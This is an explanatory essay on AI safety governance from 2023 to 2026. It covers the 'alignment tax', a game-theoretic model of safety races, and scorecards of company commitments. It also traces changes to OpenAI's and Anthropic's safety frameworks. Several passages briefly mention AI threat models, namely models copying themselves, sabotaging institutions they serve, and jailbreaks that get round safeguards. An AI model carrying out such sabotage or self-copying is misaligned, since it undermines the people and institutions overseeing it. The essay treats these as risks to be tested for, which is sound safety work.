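# What AI governance from 2023 to 2026 shows about relying on coordination to pay for safety

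## What does it mean for coordination to absorb the cost of safety?

AI safety researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of this work has a safety cost, which is the extra money, time or lost capability that comes with building or running an AI system safely. A company that tests a new model for three extra months also sells it three months later, and a company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests will turn away some harmless ones too. Safety cost is usually called the "alignment tax" or "safety tax".

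A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, compete for the same customers. If one spends money or time on safety and the others do not, it may lose business to them. One way to prevent this is coordination, which means any arrangement, by promise, law or treaty, under which rival developers bear a safety cost together. Coordination absorbs the cost in the sense that every developer still spends the money or time, but none falls behind its rivals by doing so.

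From 2023 to 2026, companies made such promises and legislators wrote such laws, and by the end some of the developers' chief executives were calling for a slowdown. How those efforts went can help researchers decide whether to work on a safety technique that only makes sense if everyone agrees to use it.

### The forms a safety cost takes

Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where an aligned AI is one that robustly tries to do what its user wants. The forum writers markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, while at the maximum tax the aligned system is useless, which leaves a choice between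 an unaligned AI and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between the two.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, also at OpenAI, divides the cost of alignment into three kinds. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate its answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between finishing a raw model and having a version fit to release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the tools existed. A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing power needed to make up the loss, which allows it to be expressed in money. If the safer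 model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the ordinary model, the tax is 100 percent. These models are several generations old, so the three categories are now more useful than the figures.

A performance tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because a raw language model is hard to steer. So customers will pay for some alignment work, but they are less keen on safeguards that restrict what they can do. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though he added that the products also differed in other ways.

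A company may also decide not to build a product at all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a company that decides against building a facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties. The paper also questions how much a company loses by delaying. Latecomers to a market can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers want, and in some industries they do better than the company that came first. If AI turned out to be like that, much of the pressure to hurry would disappear. The paper doesn't predict whether it will, and analyses the more pessimistic case in which being first is worth at least something.

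How much a given disadvantage of a safe system hurts its developer depends on what developers are competing over. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a safe system can keep up with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can have it ready about as soon. These match Leike's three taxes fairly closely.

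Kokotajlo's scenarios show why calling a safety technique "competitive" means little without saying whether it competes on date, price or quality. In one scenario, AI progress at some point becomes so fast that the first project to reach a threshold gains control of everything after it. A project that takes 100 days longer then loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AI systems take over the economy gradually, across decades, so the date hardly matters and projects compete on price and quality. The same safety proposal can do well in one scenario and badly in the other. For instance, Kokotajlo thought that training AI systems to share human values would be slow to get right but would produce cheap, capable systems once it worked, which suits the gradual scenario. Kokotajlo made these judgements in 2020 and called them "mere hot takes", but the need to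 specify the kind of competition doesn't depend on them.

### Christiano's two responses

In a 2019 talk, Christiano divided responses to the tax into reducing it and finding ways to pay it. Researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers are already building. Ways to pay it include persuading individual developers to accept it and helping groups of them coordinate. Policy work mostly falls under paying. A comment on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post of the talk, describes one branch of policy work as "improving our ability to pay technical taxes".

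Christiano's own research aimed to reduce the tax because, as *Desiderata for AI alignment* puts it, "You can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques". Christiano argued that if nobody knows how to build AI that is both safe and competitive, anyone who wants reliable control over an AI system has to give up some efficiency. The most efficient systems will then come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent that, but it is already difficult to enforce within one country, and a less prudent country may overtake one that holds back its own industry. He thought society would be willing to give up some efficiency for safety, but the more it must give up, the harder coordination becomes, so researchers should make coordination as easy as they can. The essay's target is for the share of resources that goes to alignment to shrink towards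 zero as AI systems become more powerful.

A further reason is wishful thinking. If a proposal forbids developers from using some method, researchers can easily tell that it is not fully competitive, but it is very hard to tell by how much. Researchers who allow themselves a technique that is "only a little" uncompetitive will probably underestimate how uncompetitive it is.

Coordination can still help, and Christiano gave rough numbers for how much. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, another of Christiano's essays, compares the cost of a safe system with the cost of the most efficient system that can do the same job. Christiano saw a good chance that society could handle a gap of 10 percent, but thought it pretty unlikely that society could handle a tenfold gap, because the advantage compounds. By Christiano's estimate, a tenfold boost in productivity would multiply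 an investor's relative influence between 30 and 1,000 times in a decade, so even a few holdouts would soon matter a great deal. Small gaps are easier to handle because engineers like to work on projects they believe in, and mild regulation can make up the remaining difference.

Leike was more pessimistic than Christiano about small gaps, writing that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. The two views are compatible, since Christiano assumed some informal coordination and Leike was describing a market with none. But they don't provide an agreed figure for how large a tax a developer can bear.

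Christiano also makes two qualifications. First, a developer with a long lead can use some of that lead to work on safety without any agreement, for as long as the lead lasts. Second, safety techniques that put developers at little disadvantage may not permanently remove the need to coordinate. In the abstract of *Handling destructive technology* (2016), Christiano concedes that solving the technical problem is "delaying the inevitable" as far as global coordination goes, though still worth doing.

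### Two developers and one safe design

In a simple example, two developers each earn 10 units from an AI product and can use either a safe design or an unsafe one. The safe design costs 3 units more. If only one developer chooses the safe design, it also loses 4 units of business to its rival. Each unsafe design carries some chance of a disaster that would hurt both developers, with an expected loss of 3.75 units for each of them.

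In the table, the first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B builds safely | B builds unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A builds safely | 7, 7 | −0.75, 10.25 |
| A builds unsafely | 10.25, −0.75 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If both developers build safely, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. If neither does, each bears an expected loss of 3.75 from each of the two unsafe designs and ends up with 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. If only one builds safely, it pays 3 for the safe design, loses 4 in business to its rival and bears an expected loss of 3.75 from the rival's product, so it ends up with 10 − 3 − 4 − 3.75 = −0.75. The rival gains the 4 in business and bears the same expected loss, so it ends up with 10 + 4 − 3.75 = 10.25.

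If B builds safely, A gets 7 by also building safely and 10.25 by skipping safety. If B skips safety, A gets −0.75 by building safely and 2.5 by skipping it too. Either way, A gains 3.25 by skipping safety, and B faces the same choice. So both skip it, and each gets 2.5 instead of the 7 each would have had if both had built safely.

The rule behind this is short. Write *c* for the cost of the safe design, *m* for the business a developer loses by using it alone, and *h* for the expected loss that an unsafe design brings on its own maker. A developer skips safety whenever

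*c* + *m* > *h*.

Here that is 3 + 4 > 3.75. This leaves out the equal loss of 3.75 that an unsafe design inflicts on the rival, because the developer who makes the design does not bear it. For the two developers together, the 4 only moves from one to the other, so the safe design costs 3 and prevents a loss of 7.5.

With *c* and *m* held at these values, the trap exists for any *h* between 1.5 and 7. Below 1.5, even the pair together does better by skipping safety. Above 7, each developer would build safely without any agreement. But nobody can look up the value of *h*. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* makes the related point that before a release, the danger from a faster rival is more vivid than the failure that precautions might prevent.

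The two ways out of the trap correspond to Christiano's two responses. A penalty above 3.25 on unsafe designs outweighs the gain from skipping safety, so both developers build safely and neither incurs the penalty. A reward of the same size for building safely would work equally well. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, favours incentives of this kind over simply changing the price of computing power. One such incentive is a discount on computing power for developers that pass a safety audit.

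The other solution is a cheaper technique. For a developer to adopt it alone, its cost (*c*) and the business it loses to the rival (*m*) must total less than 3.75. A technique that costs 1 and loses 2 in business would succeed, while a free one that loses 4 would fail. This is Kokotajlo's distinction again, that a free safeguard does not help much if it makes the product worse or six months late.

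A promise alone does not change the payoffs in the table. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: high trust, large shared gains, large shared losses if everyone defects, little exposure for a company that cooperates alone, and little advantage for one that defects alone. In the example, trust alone does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep the promise still gains 3.25 by breaking its own. The exposure and the advantage have to be reduced. Askell and colleagues suspect that regulation and liability have done this for drug companies, which also hurry to market but do not race to the bottom on safety, by making each company bear much of the cost of the failures it causes.

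The example leaves out how developers react to each other, since each chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while watching each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper considers is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. So profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without a government, provided the danger is large enough and falls on them. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while,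 because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The condition that the danger falls on the firms is hard to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI affect third parties and are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In the example, such harms add little to *h*, however bad they are.

### Research that depends on coordination

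Non-agentic design is the main example of a safety measure that depends on coordination. A system built to answer or predict, rather than to pursue goals by acting in the world, cannot do the work that customers hand over to agents, so a rival that sells agents will take those customers. Human oversight of every important decision also depends on coordination, because keeping a person in the loop becomes very hard and very expensive, as Krueger (2023) observed in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Limits on how much an AI system may change in the world depend on it wherever buyers want an AI that gets large things done. So do proposals to ban a whole class of training methods, if the banned methods work best. Pacing and long testing before release are the most obvious examples, because they are meant to slow developers down.

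These all have a large *m*. A non-agentic system might cost no more to build than an agent and still fail the two-developer test, because its cost is the business its developer gives up, which cheaper engineering would not recover.

### Four tests for any outcome

Four questions help to judge how much weight to give a signed pledge or a new law.

The size of the cost matters, because a developer's willingness to give up 0.1 of its 10 doesn't show that it would give up 3, let alone 7. Christiano's figures offer a rough scale, from a manageable 10 percent disadvantage to a tenfold one. The cost has to include months of delay and abilities left out of the product, as well as the safety team's budget.

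In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. The paper models three competing labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, it lasts 69 months and the probability falls to about 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because the inputs come from an illustrative scenario. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

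Would developers have paid for safety anyway? Companies buy some safety for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and finds that competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of what it spends. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. A pledge to reduce such everyday errors may therefore have added nothing. This is the hardest of the four questions to settle, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge, but it helps to know whether a company was already doing what it later promised to do.

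A commitment is tested under competitive pressure, when a rival releases something better or when keeping the promise would mean holding back a finished product. Before that, a developer that keeps its word may have had no reason to break it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Similarly, in the model that Trager and Emery-Xu helped to build, safety is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one has a slight lead and the others cut corners to catch up.

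## Did companies keep the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024?

The first attempts to get frontier developers to bear safety costs together were voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that no law enforces. In July 2023 the White House secured eight of them from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

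1. search their models for dangerous abilities and flaws, using both their own staff and outside experts ("red-teaming");
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report problems;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
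6. publish each model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public learn about AI.

None of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back. The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

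At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to more by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide what level of severe risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each would also publish a safety framework setting out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

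### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

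OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, because Palantir gets zero in the text but full marks in the score table that Wang and colleagues published with a longer version. The counts below use the zero for Palantir.

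Wang and colleagues did not estimate what each indicator would cost a company, but some are clearly cheaper than others.

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| It describes what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It says what people should not use the model for | 15 |
| It shares information about risks through such a forum | 7 |
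| It publishes its safety evaluations | 5 |
| It red-teams for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is unsurprising because these descriptions are also advertising. All 16 also got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Testing for the whole list of risks takes staff and time, and a safety team with real authority can delay a launch.

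Cost does not explain all the scores, though. Half the companies scored zero on rewards for reporting problems, even though a reward programme is fairly cheap and works better if people know about it. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which should not be expensive either. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 percent.

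### What public evidence leaves out

A zero in this study may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did not publish what it did. Only the sixth commitment asked companies to publish anything. Secrecy is easiest to defend for weight security, because details of a company's defences could help a thief. Some signatories also hardly developed models, so they had few weights to protect. The 17 percent average is therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than it looks. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three weight-security indicators, so some disclosure was possible.

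Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is harder to score how well companies did the work than whether they did it. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, and the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Wang and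 colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on this commitment. Either the programmes had improved or the two assessments used different standards.

Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the White House text mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

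A commitment to give a government access to a model before release is easier to check, because the government knows whether it received that access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

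### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul deadline is also easy to check, since a company either published a framework or didn't. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included twelve frameworks. Ten came from the original 16 signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

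The figure of ten out of 16 overstates what the Seoul summit achieved. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before the summit. At most seven of the original signatories therefore wrote their first framework because of it, and xAI's was still a draft in March 2025. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral.

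The hardest and most expensive part of the promise was to stop developing a model if its risks could not be brought below the company's threshold. In the December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the ten frameworks from original signatories included conditions for halting deployment, but only six included conditions for halting development. So ten of the 16 companies that made this promise at Seoul had no published rule for when to halt development. The total number of frameworks was still twelve, nine months after the March count.

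### Missing and late model reports

Developers usually release a major model with a system card or model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI pointed to its safety framework and to a 2023 post that limited its safety-testing priorities to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

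That is the scope of the July 2023 commitments, so OpenAI's defence is consistent with what it signed. But this reading makes the promise very narrow, because a company has to report only when it takes the lead. Under the September wording, the question would be whether GPT-4.1 was more powerful overall than OpenAI's own best model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but that doesn't establish whether it was more powerful overall.

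The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google made the model available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until April, and said this was because the March release was experimental. But many people can use an experimental release, and a report published afterwards can't help them decide whether to trust it. OpenAI's argument relied on the definition of a frontier model and Google's on the definition of a full release, and the commitments left room for both.

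### The 2026 scorecard

Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline.

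The index grades safety practices in general, including many that no company promised, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. The pattern across the six areas is more informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for sharing information (B+, B- and B-) and their worst for preparing to control extremely capable AI (D+, D+ and D). The reviewers found that almost no company let a truly independent party review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished their work.

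The index also covers the second White House commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but didn't say which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. This is some progress on the commitment, but outsiders can't tell how much.

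The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That might explain a low score for built-in safeguards, but not the lack of a framework.

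### The four tests

Most of the commitments cost companies little. Writing a report, joining a forum or paying people who find bugs uses very little of a large developer's budget and does not make its product worse. In the two-developer example, each would cost a fraction of a unit, far less than the safe design. The Seoul promise to halt development could have cost far more, but most signatories never turned it into a written rule.

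Neither set of promises covered every rival. The White House list did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The Seoul commitments added xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. A company that signed and then held back a model would still have faced competitors that had not signed.

The best performers might also have done much of this without signing. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69 percent in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were also the six highest scorers. The forum may have helped its members comply, or companies already interested in safety may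 be more likely to join. Nobody recorded what each company was doing before it signed, which would have helped to separate these two explanations.

There is less evidence on how the commitments held up under competitive pressure, and most of it is discouraging. The Washington Post reported that in 2024 OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week, less than a year after it promised the White House that it would red-team new models. An OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI did test the model, so it arguably kept its promise, but it kept the tests short. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some had made their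 restraint depend on what their competitors did.

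## How did developers change their own safety frameworks under competition?

Developers can revise the safety frameworks they write for themselves. OpenAI did so in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026, and both gave themselves more room to proceed if their rivals were less careful.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A typical rule in a safety framework has three parts: a dangerous ability (the capability threshold), a test for it, and the safeguards the developer promises if a model has it.

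OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has such rules for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI tests for this with automated questions on every stage of making a biological weapon, and sometimes with slower checks such as laboratory studies. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must secure its weights and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For example, it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do, or give access only to people it trusts.

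OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, rather than relying on test scores alone. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice.

A model reaches the Critical threshold in biology if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI promised to stop developing such a model until the company had worked out which safeguards would be adequate. A High rating takes staff time and may lose a developer some customers, but a halt could make it lose its place among the leaders.

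### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version, the framework's second, has a section on "marginal risk", the danger that one company's model adds to what other models can already do. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, lists four conditions. OpenAI must:

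1. rigorously confirm that the situation has really changed;
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful of these conditions, because a company will hesitate to loosen its safeguards if it has to admit doing so. The third and fourth conditions are weakest when OpenAI would want to use the clause. Once a dangerous model without safeguards is available to everyone, a second one may add little risk, so OpenAI could more easily argue that loosening its own safeguards does no further harm. It could also easily remain more protective than a rival that has no safeguards.

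Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. The company would have to announce any use of it, and when a model came close to a Critical threshold in August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter controls instead.

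The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the risks needed a response from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society would have to respond too, but did not think this let OpenAI "off the hook". Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

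In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman made the more basic objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The new version was still more sensibly organised than the old one, and it covered the risk of misaligned models inside the company much better. If the objection is right, the clause about rivals matters less than it seems to, because a company can relax a vague requirement without invoking the clause.

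### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to wait, regardless of what competitors did.

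The promise was meant to make Anthropic do its safety work faster. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR, explains that a company will take protections more seriously if its policy forbids training the next model without them. Anthropic grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so nobody could say what the most demanding part of the promise would require.

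In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise but relaxed some of the rules around it. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. Not every change relaxed the rules, since Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI research.

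In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard and activated ASL-3's expensive safeguards for the first time. The amended standard no longer required it to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that for biological and chemical weapons the main danger was many users getting round the safeguards, and that only a few employees would be able to steal a model. Activating ASL-3 involved classifiers, which are AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, along with access controls, rewards for people who found jailbreaks, and tighter security.

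ASL-3 is the best example of a developer paying for safety because of its own framework. Anthropic developed better classifiers to comply with its rule, and it activated the safeguards although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could afford these measures, and when announcing the next major version of the policy, it wrote that it had managed this alone and at "reasonable costs" (Anthropic, 2026). Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, which reduces any disadvantage from being first.

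### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July explains this as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it removed the promise before competition had forced it to decide whether to keep it.

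The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| AI systems become able to | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
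| replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same case for well-funded and skilled teams, probably with much stronger security |
| sabotage institutions that rely on them | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong case that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
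| automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Record and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, and research extreme security | Make a strong case that neither state-backed teams nor the developer's own staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation by itself for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such prediction for new weapons. It expects to lead the industry on automated research but guarantees no particular level of safety there. Its firm plans therefore fall furthest short of its recommendations where the safeguards would be hardest to build. Some of those safeguards may be impossible for any company to build. A report that Anthropic cites, by the research organisation RAND, found that a security standard able to stop the most capable state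 hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Three new requirements are supposed to make up for the lost promise. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but is not bound to meet. It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of reaching that goal when it set it. The roadmap now also covers the pace of AI development. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the subject, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

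Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If its models pose a significant risk, the report must say so, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic may still go ahead by arguing that it adds little to the existing danger. But if that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company. Anthropic must then also explain how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own. This process is more open than OpenAI's use of baseline risk. But the trust's approval may not be much of an obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

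The third requirement is external review, which applies only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold, and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection.

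### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy, headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out when Anthropic would still hold back.

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

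If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection. It will delay as long as necessary in this case too.

If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything.

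None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait if a close competitor has weak safeguards. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances too, and the company would "strongly consider" doing so but is not required to.

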